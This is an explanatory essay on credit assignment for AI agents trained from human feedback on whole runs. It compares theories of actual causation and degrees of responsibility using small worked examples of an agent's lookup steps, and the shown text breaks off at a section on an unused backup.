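# Actual causation as a basis for credit assignment in human feedback

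## What has to be decided when a person judges a whole run?

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step in a sequence of decisions helped or hurt the outcome. A football club faces it after a losing season, when the board has to decide how much to blame the coach, the transfers and bad luck. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It is especially hard when the program takes dozens of steps and the reward comes from a person who looks only at the finished work.

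Philosophers and computer scientists have built formal theories of actual causation, the relation between one particular event and one particular outcome. Such a theory applies to only part of the question "Which steps earned this verdict?", because that question combines several, and only one of them is about causes.

### Runs, returns and advantages

The agent is the program that acts. At each step it is in some state, takes an action (a search, a line of code, a message to the user) and observes what happens. Its policy determines the probability of each action in each state. A run, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of steps and observations, ending in an outcome. The return of a run is its total reward. Many agents get a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the return equals that reward.

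Both the policy and the world involve chance, so the same agent can set out from the same state and end with different returns. The average over all the possible continuations is the expected return. An agent that would finish its task in 70 of 100 continuations has an expected return of 0.7. The advantage of an action is the expected return after it minus the expected return before the agent chose it:

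Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in that state and then follows its usual policy. Suppose V(s) is 0.7 and the agent picks a search engine that gives it a 60% chance of success. The advantage of that choice is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The agent may still succeed by using that search engine.

Agents built on large language models usually take 10 to more than 100 turns per run, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). The paper cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write. Some common training methods assign the same advantage to every token of a run. When a run is penalized, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

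If a run has ten steps and each went either well or badly, there are 1,024 possible patterns. A single yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, enough on average to halve that number. The rest of the information needed to tell which steps went well has to come from other runs, or from knowledge of how the steps affect one another.

Judgments of other runs do help assign credit. *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains why it can work to reward every action that came before a good result. Useless and harmful actions share in some rewards and some penalties, which roughly cancel, and the good actions come out ahead on average. The method is very noisy, however. The essay also suggests that it depends on repeatedly meeting the same kind of situation, so it poorly suits an agent whose users each bring a different task and judge it once.

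### The problem since Minsky

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Minsky thought equal credit would work only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and he preferred to break a task into subgoals, each with its own signal of success.

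An early attempt to pass credit along a chain failed in John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s. Small rules competed for influence, and a rule that produced a good output received credit and passed part of it back to the rules that had activated it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes how some parasitic rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. The scheme credited rules for coming before a success in the right chain, whether or not they had helped to bring it about.

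A verdict on a whole run poses the problem of temporal credit assignment, which is how to divide credit among the steps. The term was in use by 1984, when it appeared in the title of Sutton's thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) proposed learning from the change between successive predictions instead of waiting to compare each one with the final result. If an agent's estimated chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after a step, that step gets credit for the increase immediately. The difficulty is then getting good estimates. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* distinguishes the temporal problem from the structural one of dividing credit among the internal parts that produced a single action.

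Language-model agents have brought it back in force. Zhang counts 56 new credit-assignment methods for such models between January 2024 and July 2026.

### What people give, and what they leave open

People can give feedback on stretches of behaviour of any size. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 framework covering 141 papers, distinguishes feedback on a single state or action, on a segment, on a whole episode and on the agent's behaviour in general. The owner of a household robot might mark one movement as wrong, praise the way it folded a shirt, rate the whole afternoon's laundry, or say that shirts belong on hangers. The owner can also say what the robot should have done instead, such as walk around the carpet. This last kind of remark includes a causal claim, because it implies that the carpet would have stayed dry if the robot had done so.

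Coarse feedback is cheap and gives the judge context, but the credit still has to be divided among the steps in some other way. Fine feedback is easier to learn from but tedious to give, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports accuracy above 90% for success-or-failure labels on whole runs, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of labelling steps. It also criticises step labels as subjective. The reported accuracy, however, applies only to judgments of the outcome. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for annotating agents' steps, is motivated by the opposite concern, that a run-level label counts a run as a success whenever the agent answers correctly, whatever happened on the way.

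A preference between two runs looks more informative than a thumbs-up, but somebody must still decide how it relates to the steps. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made an influential choice. They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and assumed that every step carries a hidden reward, that a clip is worth the sum of these, and that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum:

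P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the two sums. If R₁ is one point higher than R₂, clip 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. The program then searches for step rewards that fit all the recorded preferences. Moving a point from one step to another in the same clip doesn't change the sum, so the two steps' separate rewards can't be determined from one comparison. Separating them requires comparisons in which one step appears without the other.

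The sum may also be the wrong thing to fit. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with regret, which adds up how much expected return each action lost compared with the best action available. In one example, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel picked at random. One exit has a sheep on it, and coming out there loses 50 points and ends the drive. The paper compares two drives, one with a better outcome and the other with better decisions. A person might choose between them by judging either the outcome or the driving, but the recorded preference doesn't show which. When the researchers trained people to apply one of the two standards, their preferences followed it closely. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

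Even live reward, which a trainer gives while the agent is acting, is hard to match to the step it concerns when the agent is fast. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the human delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the trainer was responding to something 6 to 24 decisions back. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) applied each score to whatever the agent had been doing between 4 and 0.2 seconds earlier. This was good enough to train an agent that beat humans at an Atari bowling game with 15 minutes of feedback. But the rule is based on reaction times, so it would be useless for a verdict on an hour's work.

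A score needs interpreting even when it clearly applies to a single step. MacGlashan and colleagues had online participants train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells, and score each move from −50 to 50. In the final episode, all participants saw the same mediocre route. Those who had watched the dog do worse before gave its first move an average of 9.8. Those who had already seen the mediocre route gave the same move −18.3, and those used to a perfect dog gave it −10.8. Advantage, which compares an action with what the agent would usually achieve, explains the change of sign. A step can therefore be praised at one point in training and criticized later, even if its effect on the outcome stays the same.

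### Cause, blame and training

Assigning credit to each step of a run involves three different questions: what caused the outcome, who or what is to blame for it, and which behaviour training should strengthen.

Whether an action caused an outcome, whether the agent is to blame, and whether training should discourage the action are separate questions that can easily have different answers. Suppose an agent copies a price from a supplier's official page, the page is out of date, and the invoice is wrong. Copying the price helped cause the error. How much the agent is to blame depends on what it could have known and what standard of care applied, and much of the blame may fall on whoever maintains the page. Whether training should discourage the behaviour depends on how often such pages are wrong and how much extra work a second check would add over thousands of future invoices. Or suppose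 an agent deletes a folder without asking and the folder happens to be empty. The deletion caused no harm, but most people would still want the agent to stop deleting folders without asking. Similarly, a safety check that finds nothing wrong may change nothing today and still be well worth keeping.

Published definitions of credit assignment mix these questions. Pignatelli and colleagues collect six paraphrases of Minsky's problem and find that they agree informally. But one of the six is about how much earlier actions contributed to an outcome already observed, which is a question about one past run. Another is about an action's influence on future rewards, which is a question about many future runs. *The Credit Assignment Problem* is about training. It defines the task as "turning feedback into strategy improvements", so causes matter only as far as they help with that.

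Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which the agent's first move alone determines the return. Every later move is optimal, because no alternative would have done better, but none of them contributed to the success. Pignatelli and colleagues also note that causal knowledge holds up when circumstances change but is notoriously hard to extract from correlations, while expected returns are easier to learn but more brittle. Zhang warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified number called credit.

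### Causal models and interventions

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of general causation, about a tendency. "Anna's smoking caused her lung cancer" is a claim of actual causation, which philosophers also call token causation (unrelated to a language model's tokens). The general claim can be true even if the claim about Anna is false, for example if asbestos caused her tumour. Advantage concerns general causation, since it describes how an action tends to turn out from a given state under a given policy, and it has the same value whether this run ended well or badly. A person who asks which steps produced this answer is asking about actual causation.

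Most modern theories of actual causation use structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. Such a model has variables, an equation that fixes each variable from its direct causes, and background conditions that determine whatever the equations do not. In a model of a barometer, for example, the variable Low is 1 if the air pressure is low, and its value depends on the day's weather. The other equations are Needle = Low and Storm = Low, so someone who sees the needle drop has good reason to expect a storm.

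An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. Pushing a barometer's needle down with a finger replaces the equation Needle = Low with Needle = 1. The equation for Storm still contains only Low, so the weather stays the same. Observing that the needle is down therefore gives a different answer about the storm than setting it down does, and a record of past runs contains only observations.

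We work out what would have happened in a particular run if one step had been different by keeping the background conditions as they were, replacing the equation for that step, and recomputing the rest. The competing definitions of actual cause all build on this procedure but differ over which other variables to hold fixed. Nobody has the full equations for a real agent at work, so the theory is easiest to test on runs small enough for us to write all the equations down.

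### Two runs

A user gives an agent the area of a town and asks for its population density. The agent can look up the population in a census database (A) or in an encyclopedia (B). It then divides the population by the area (C) and closes with a polite sentence (D). Each variable is 1 if the agent takes that step successfully and 0 otherwise. A failed lookup returns nothing rather than a wrong figure, and C records only whether the agent does the arithmetic correctly.

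In the Redundant run, the agent routinely consults both sources, and all four steps go well. In the Backup run, it consults the encyclopedia only if the database fails, and the encyclopedia always has the figure whenever the agent checks. The database works, so the agent never opens the encyclopedia. The user sees a correct answer and approves in both runs, so each has a return of 1. In the equations, u stands for a background condition.

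| | Redundant run | Backup run |
|---|---|---|
| First lookup | A = u_A | A = u_A |
| Second lookup | B = u_B | B = 1 − A |
| Calculation | C = u_C | C = u_C |
| Polite closing | D = u_D | D = u_D |
| Outcome | Success = (A or B) and C | Success = (A or B) and C |
| Background conditions | u_A = u_B = u_C = u_D = 1 | u_A = u_C = u_D = 1 |
| What happened | A = 1, B = 1, C = 1, D = 1, Success = 1 | A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, D = 1, Success = 1 |

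## Which steps count as causes of the outcome?

The simplest test of whan event caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. David Hume defined a cause along these lines in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers call this the but-for test, and ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. In a structural causal model, an event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and setting X to some other value would have prevented the outcome.

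In the Redundant run, only the calculation passes the but-for test. If we set C to 0, the agent has a population figure but no density, and Success becomes 0. D doesn't appear in the equation for Success. If we set A to 0, the encyclopedia still supplies the population figure, and if we set B to 0, the database does. So neither lookup is a but-for cause of the correct answer, although the agent needed at least one of them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two or more events were each enough for the outcome.

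Only C passes the but-for test in the Backup run too, and the mistake is worse here. If A is set to 0, the agent goes to the encyclopedia, which has the figure, so the answer is still right. But in the actual run, the figure came only from the database. This is preemption, in which one event produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it otherwise. The better an agent's fallbacks are, the fewer of its steps pass the but-for test.

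In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis tried to repair the test by counting an event as a cause if a chain of but-for links joins it to the outcome. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, object that some causes have no such chain, and that some chains link an event to an outcome it didn't cause. Suppose a doctor treats a patient on Monday for an illness that isn't fatal. Tuesday's doctor therefore doesn't give him a second dose, which would kill him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and holding back kept the patient alive. But Monday's treatment didn't keep him alive, since without it he would have had his only dose on Tuesday and survived. Passing credit back link by link, as Holland's classifier systems did, can therefore reward a step for an outcome it didn't cause.

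### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it in altered circumstances. Success didn't depend on the database lookup in the actual circumstances, but it would have without the encyclopedia. They call such a hypothetical setting of the other variables a contingency. It is hard to decide which contingencies to allow, because with few enough restrictions the outcome can be made to depend on almost any event.

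They published their original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, added a modified one. All three have the same form. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′ for X, and a contingency W = w for some of the other variables, such that the outcome doesn't happen when we set X to x′ and W to w.
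3. X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies conditions 1 and 2.

X can be one variable or several taken together. Without the third condition, if dropping a lit match caused a fire, dropping the match and sneezing would also count together as a cause.

The versions differ only in condition 2. In the original version, the contingency can set W to any values, including ones that never occurred. But when we return X to its actual value and keep W at w, the outcome must happen, even if we also restore any subset of the remaining variables to their actual values. This requirement is meant to exclude contingencies that interfere with the process that actually led to the outcome.

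The updated definition has a stronger safeguard, prompted by a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl about a prisoner and a loaded gun. An agent can get into the same situation. Suppose it can take a website down either by writing a faulty configuration file and restarting the server, or by deleting the database:

Down = (Faulty and Restart) or Deleted

The agent writes the faulty file, never restarts the server, and deletes the database. The deletion takes the site down. The original definition also counts the faulty file as a cause, because if the agent had restarted the server and left the database alone, the site would have gone down with the faulty file but not with a correct one. The updated definition requires that, with the faulty file, the site still go down when we impose only part of that contingency. If the agent leaves the database alone but doesn't restart the server, the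 site stays up despite the faulty file, so the file is not a cause.

The modified definition has a simpler rule, which lets us freeze other variables only at their actual values. Nobody restarted the server, so we can't suppose that someone did. The safeguard then holds automatically, and Halpern drops it.

His modified definition also avoids making causes depend on options that nobody took. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the original and updated definitions, B's dumping is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. Under the modified definition, only A's dumping is a cause. That isn't obviously right either, because Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor.

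### Both runs under the three definitions

Every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions, without the need to hold anything fixed. C is a but-for cause in both runs, so it is a cause in both. D is never a cause, because no contingency makes Success depend on it.

Under the original definition, we can test A in the Redundant run using the contingency B = 0. The run then fails with A = 0 and succeeds with A = 1, so A is a cause. By the same argument, B is a cause too, and the updated definition gives the same results. The modified definition rules out this contingency because B was actually 1. Whatever we freeze, the run still succeeds with A = 0 because it has the encyclopedia's figure, so A is not a cause by itself, and neither is B. The run fails only if both are set to 0, so "A = 1 and B = 1" is a single joint cause, and each lookup is part of it.

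Halpern counts this as an advantage. If the agent had needed both lookups, say one for the population and one for the area, each would have been a cause by itself. The modified definition distinguishes the two situations, while the original gives the same causes in both. He also observes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense. He proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two.

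In the Backup run, all three definitions make the database lookup a cause. The agent never opened the encyclopedia, so we can freeze B at 0. Setting A to 0 then gives

Success = (0 or 0) and 1 = 0

and A passes. Leaving the encyclopedia closed (B = 0) is not a cause of success, since opening it could never have made the run fail. The modified definition thus gives the answer most of us would give by looking at where the figure came from. It gets there, however, by way of a strange situation in which the database fails and an agent that always consults the encyclopedia in such cases doesn't do so.

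### NESS, Beckers and Hall

Legal scholars had a different reason to move beyond the but-for test. If 50 kilograms are enough to kill the fish in the polluted river, each company's dumping would have killed them without the other's, so neither company counts as a cause under that test. Under the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that event. In the Redundant run, A and C form such a set, and so do B and C, so A, B and C all pass. D fails because both sets are sufficient without it.

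Whether A passes depends on what "enough" means. In the Backup run, C is enough in the sense that if the calculation goes well, the agent's fallback guarantees a right answer. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls this weak sufficiency, and under it A is not a necessary element of the set {A, C}. A set of events is directly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values all the other variables take. C alone is not directly sufficient, because A and B could both be 0, but A and C together are. A therefore passes under direct sufficiency, because the set needs it.

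Beckers combined six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions of actual cause. One is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition, but none matches the original or updated definitions. The modified definition in effect adds "the encyclopedia stayed closed" to the set, so that weak sufficiency gives the right result. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) apply the modified definition to incidents involving several AI agents, after discarding commands whose effects never reached the outcome. They prove that this procedure agrees with the NESS test in monotone models, where adding a candidate event can never undo the outcome.

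Beckers prefers a definition based on strong sufficiency. A set of events is strongly sufficient for an outcome if it leads there through a network of intermediate events: the set is directly sufficient for the first of these, those are directly sufficient for the next, and so on up to the outcome. X = x is a cause if it belongs to a strongly sufficient set of actual events, and changing X to some other value would make the set no longer sufficient through any part of that network.

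Beckers's definition differs from the modified one when one event follows automatically from another. Suppose our agent opens the encyclopedia only to double-check a figure it has already found, so that B = A. The database lookup is now a but-for cause, since without it neither lookup happens. Under the modified definition, the encyclopedia lookup is not a cause, or even part of one. Under Beckers's definition it is a cause, because with C it was sufficient for success. In the original example, from Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), the members of a gang obey their leader's order to shoot a victim together. Rosenberg and Glymour thought it morally intolerable to call only the leader's action a cause. But much of that intuition may arise because each gang member could have refused. An automatic double-check involves no such choice, so the case for calling it a cause is weaker.

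A voting example gives Beckers stronger support. Five voters choose between yes and no. If voters 1 and 2 agree, their choice wins. If voter 1 disagrees with all four others, voter 1's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. Suppose voters 1 and 2 vote yes and the other three vote no, so yes wins. If only voter 2's vote changes, voter 1 stands alone against four and yes still wins. If the votes of voters 2 and 3 both change, no wins by majority. Under the modified definition, voter 3's no vote is therefore part of a cause of yes winning. Halpern agrees with Beckers that only the first two votes should count as causes, but gets that result by adding variables for which voting rule applied, while Beckers gets it without them.

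However, his definition can credit a choice that could not have mattered. Suppose a file is available on three mirror sites, and the agent either picks Mirror 1 or lets a coin choose between the other two. All three work, so no contingency makes getting the file depend on whether the agent picks Mirror 1. Beckers describes a case with this structure, and his definition counts the pick as a cause because it alone determines which mirror is used, while the alternative also needs the coin. He finds both verdicts plausible. But for someone assigning credit, this looks like a serious drawback, since training would reward a preference that makes no difference.

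The philosopher Ned Hall has argued that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. The database lookup in the Backup run produced the answer even though the answer didn't depend on it. Hall also considers a variant of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the H-account, which requires a path from cause to outcome on which every variable keeps its actual value under the contingency. The H-account gives sensible results in both runs, but adding a variable to the model can change them. If the model of the Redundant run includes a counter for how many sources supplied the figure, testing A means setting B to 0, which changes the counter from 2 to 1. The counter lies on the path from A to Success, so A is no longer a cause. Halpern makes the same objection with a machine that tallies votes, and argues that only the final outcome should have to stay the same.

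| Theory | Causes in the Redundant run | Causes in the Backup run |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | C | C |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | A, B, C | A, C |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | C; A and B jointly | A, C |
| H-account | A, B, C | A, C |
| Beckers's definition | A, B, C | A, C |

### Bogus prevention and what is normal

An assassin has poison ready but decides not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. According to Halpern, most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival. Philosophers call this bogus prevention. Agents often do something similar, such as running a repair step on input that was already well formed.

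The antidote is a cause under the original and updated definitions, because survival would have depended on it if the assassin had used the poison. Under the modified definition, the antidote isn't a cause by itself, but "antidote and no poison" is a joint cause. The modified definition therefore helps only a little if we treat parts of causes as causes, because the antidote is part of that joint cause.

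This case has the same equations as the two lookups in the Redundant run. Survival requires an antidote or the absence of poison, and both were present. Finding the population requires the database or the encyclopedia, and both supplied it. Crediting the lookups seems reasonable and crediting the antidote doesn't, but any definition that uses only the equations has to treat them the same way. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, had argued that standard accounts lack a distinction between a system's default state and deviations from it. He also proposed his own theory, and Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, replied with counterexamples to it.

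Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock keep the equations and also rank possible situations by how normal they are. Normality can reflect what usually happens or what ought to happen, and both affect people's causal judgments. To show that an event is a cause, we must describe a situation in which the event and the outcome are both absent. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that situation as evidence only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. For the antidote, that situation is one where the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing. Under reasonable assumptions, this is not at least as normal as the actual situation, so the antidote is neither a cause nor part of one.

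In a harder variant, the assassin poisons the coffee only if the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three Halpern-Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because the target would die if we kept the poison in the cup and removed the antidote. Halpern again appeals to normality, because an assassin who poisons coffee that has no antidote in it contradicts the story.

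But this variant has the same equations as the lookups in the Backup run. The antidote corresponds to the database lookup, and the absence of poison corresponds to the encyclopedia lookup, which happens only if the database fails. The evidence that the database lookup was a cause is a situation in which the database fails and the agent doesn't open the encyclopedia, which contradicts the agent's routine just as much as the other situation contradicts the assassin's plan. To count the database lookup as a cause but not the antidote, we have to rank the two situations differently, using a judgment that the equations can't supply. We might argue, for example, that leaving a page unopened is less strange than an assassin acting against his own plan.

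A strict use of normality would also remove most of the credit for routine good work. If the agent nearly always does its arithmetic correctly, a run in which it gets the division wrong is less normal than the actual run. Step C, the only step that is a cause under every definition in the table, then no longer counts as a cause of success, much as we don't usually name oxygen as the cause of a forest fire. That suits an investigator looking for something unusual, but it is less suitable for a trainer who wants to know which steps to preserve. Similarly, an action that the agent always takes in a given state has an advantage of zero.

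Normality is more useful for omissions. Halpern and Pearl imagine a hospital with 100 doctors, where the one assigned to a patient forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the other 99 could have given it, so if the model has a variable for each of them, each one's inaction is a cause of his staying ill. Similarly, when an agent's run fails, every skipped check that would have caught the error can count as a cause. A ranking by what ought to happen can single out the assigned doctor's omission, or the skipped check that the agent's instructions required.

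Adding normality doesn't always help, though. Suppose an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If the model has variables for whether each track is blocked, the original and updated definitions make the flip a cause of the train's arrival, because the flip would have mattered if the left-hand track had been blocked. Halpern and Hitchcock exclude that contingency as abnormal. But, as Schumacher pointed out in 2014, if both tracks are actually blocked, the same definitions make the flip a cause of the train's not arriving. Normality can't exclude the contingency in this case, because it is a clear track, which is more normal than what happened. The modified definition avoids both mistakes in this model. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized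 Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found other sequences of decisions in which the Halpern-Pearl definitions give counterintuitive causes even with normality added.

### What counts as one step?

All these definitions take the list of variables as given, and changing the list can change which steps count as causes. For example, if we record the two lookups in the Redundant run as one step called "find the population", that step is a but-for cause, but neither lookup is one if we record them separately.

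Verdicts can change even if the two lookups remain separate variables. Suppose we add three variables for how the agent got the figure: from the database only, from the encyclopedia only, or from both. Under the modified definition, we can freeze "database only" and "encyclopedia only" at 0, their actual values. Setting A to 0 then makes "both" 0 as well, so the agent has no figure and the run fails. A has become a cause by itself, and so has B. Now suppose we add only the "encyclopedia only" variable and write

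Success = (A or EncyclopediaOnly) and C

A is still a cause, but B is no longer even part of one.

| Variables in the model of the Redundant run | Database lookup (A) | Encyclopedia lookup (B) |
|---|---|---|
| The two lookups | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause |
| Also "database only", "encyclopedia only" and "both" | Cause | Cause |
| Also "encyclopedia only" | Cause | Not a cause |

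Halpern makes this point with a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match. The three models give the same outcome for every combination of A, B and C. Someone could therefore rerun the agent any number of times, switching only these steps on and off, without learning which model to use. They would have to look inside the run, for example to see which of the two figures the agent used in its calculation.

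The choice of variables can change which events count as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and shatters it. If the model has variables only for the throws and the shattering, the two throws play symmetrical roles. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits the bottle, and then only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. A model of an agent that sends two requests at once and uses the first reply needs similar variables. It can distinguish the actual cause from the preempted one only if it includes a variable whose value would have been different if the preempted one had produced the outcome.

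The objection is that a theory doesn't establish what caused what if its results change with the modeller's choices. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as "a feature of our model, not a bug". They argue that people who disagree about a cause are often disagreeing about which model best represents the situation, and that in court they settle the matter with evidence, such as which side of the body a bullet entered. Halpern adds that including variables for a mechanism shows that we care how the outcome came about.

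The reply works well when people can argue about the model and look for evidence, but less well when software divides a run into steps automatically. Two developers who log the same agent differently can then get different causes, even though neither has made a claim about how the agent works. The choice of background conditions also matters, because only variables with their own equations can be causes. If the user's ambiguous request is part of the background, it cannot count as a cause of the failure under any Halpern-Pearl definition.

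### How hard it is to compute

Even with a complete model, finding the causes can take a very long time. Computer scientists classify problems by how their difficulty grows with size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes", and co-NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proof of a "no". Σ₂ᴾ is believed to be harder, and its problems are to decide whether some choice works against every possible reply. Π₂ᴾ contains the same problems with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. A problem in D₁ᴾ combines one question from NP with one from co-NP, and a problem in D₂ᴾ combines one from Σ₂ᴾ with one from Π₂ᴾ. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

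Halpern gives these results for deciding whether a particular event, or combination of events, is a cause:

| Definition | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete |
| Modified, for a single event | NP-complete |

The original definition requires a contingency that works no matter which of the remaining variables we restore, so deciding whether an event is a cause is a problem in Σ₂ᴾ. Its causes are always single events, so we don't need to check that they are minimal. The updated definition allows joint causes, and checking that they are minimal adds a problem in Π₂ᴾ. The modified definition doesn't need the requirement about restoring variables, so we can quickly check a proposed list of variables to freeze.

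Halpern's proof shows that finding that list is the hard part. Halpern starts with any logical formula with variables X₁ to Xₙ and builds a model in which each of them copies a switch, X₀. The outcome Y is 1 if the switch is on and the formula is true, and 0 otherwise. The switch is off, so every variable is 0. To find out whether the switch being off caused Y = 0, we turn it on and choose which of the other variables to freeze at 0. Each choice assigns true or false to the variables in the formula. The switch is a cause exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete.

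This matters little for small runs. Testing A in the Backup run means considering at most eight ways of freezing B, C and D. In a run of 64 steps, with one variable per step, a brute-force search would have to consider about nine quintillion ways of freezing the other 63. These are worst-case results, however, and many of a run's steps may not interact. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, identify restricted kinds of model in which the computation is tractable. Du and Chen first reduce an incident to the messages with a recorded path to the outcome, then search that smaller set exhaustively. They measure how large the set can get before the search becomes too slow for interactive use. Their approach relies on the record capturing every way the agents influenced one another.

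## How much responsibility does each cause bear?

A yes-or-no test treats all causes alike. The original Halpern-Pearl definition counts both lookups and the calculation as causes in the Redundant run, although only the calculation was indispensable. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended the original definition so that such causes get different numbers. Their degree of responsibility is

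dr = 1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the event. A but-for cause needs no changes, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. An event that isn't a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5, any one of his six voters could have made him lose by switching, so each has degree 1. If he wins 11 to 0, five other voters must switch, bringing the count to 6–5, before a given voter's switch would change the result. N is therefore 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. If he wins 1,001 to 0, each voter has degree 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has degree 0.

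In the Redundant run, success depends on the calculation (C) as things stand, so C has degree 1. Success depends on the database lookup (A) only after we change one other variable, by removing the encyclopedia lookup (B), so A has degree 1/2. B has degree 1/2 for the same reason. The polite closing (D) has degree 0, so the four degrees add up to 2.

### Why the degrees don't add up to 1

The formula measures, for each event separately, how close the outcome came to depending on that event. It does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the causes. In a 6–5 vote, the winning voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6, and in an 11–0 vote they add up to 11/6. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

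We could turn the degrees into shares by dividing each by their total. In the Redundant run, the calculation would then get half the credit and each lookup a quarter. But this adds an assumption about fair division that isn't part of the theory. It also changes comparisons between cases. The only voter in a 1–0 election and one of the winner's 100 voters in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, but dividing by the total leaves the first at 1 and reduces the second to 1/100. Chockler and Halpern agree that the voter in the larger election may feel less responsible, and suggest using the Shapley value, which produces shares, to distinguish the two cases.

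The law doesn't always treat partial responsibility as a share either. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at Ned's $100 bottle, both rocks hit at once, and either would have broken it. Each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under a standard doctrine of American tort law, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, not just $50, if Billy can't pay. If it took both rocks to break the bottle, each throw would have degree 1, but Ned would still be owed only $100 in total.

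A low degree of responsibility can be a good sign, because it can reflect redundancy. Engineers checking a program may require that some condition hold at least once. If it holds in three of the program's states, each state has degree 1/3, and the program would still meet the requirement if the condition failed in any two of them. An agent that confirms a figure in three places has the same kind of redundancy, so each lookup gets a lower degree.

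The formula also ignores the size of each contribution. In one example, a person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch, which can bear 999, collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people degree 1/2, but this looks like a slip. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their own formula both have degree 1. The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds, because then either load is enough. Their proposed remedy is to give each variable a weight and use

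weight of X / (weight of X + weight of the variables in the contingency)

which gives 0.9 for the larger load and 0.1 for the smaller. Pounds are an obvious weight for garbage. It is much less obvious what the weight of a web search or a line of code should be.

A cause's degree of responsibility also depends on how variables are grouped. If one variable stands for the other ten voters in the 11–0 election, the remaining voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2, because we need to change only that variable. Similarly, if an agent makes six interchangeable lookups, each has a degree of 1/6, but if five of them are logged as a single step, the sixth's degree rises to 1/2.

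### A backup that never ran

In the Backup run, the encyclopedia stayed closed. If we hold it closed, success depends on the database lookup. Should holding it closed count as a change?

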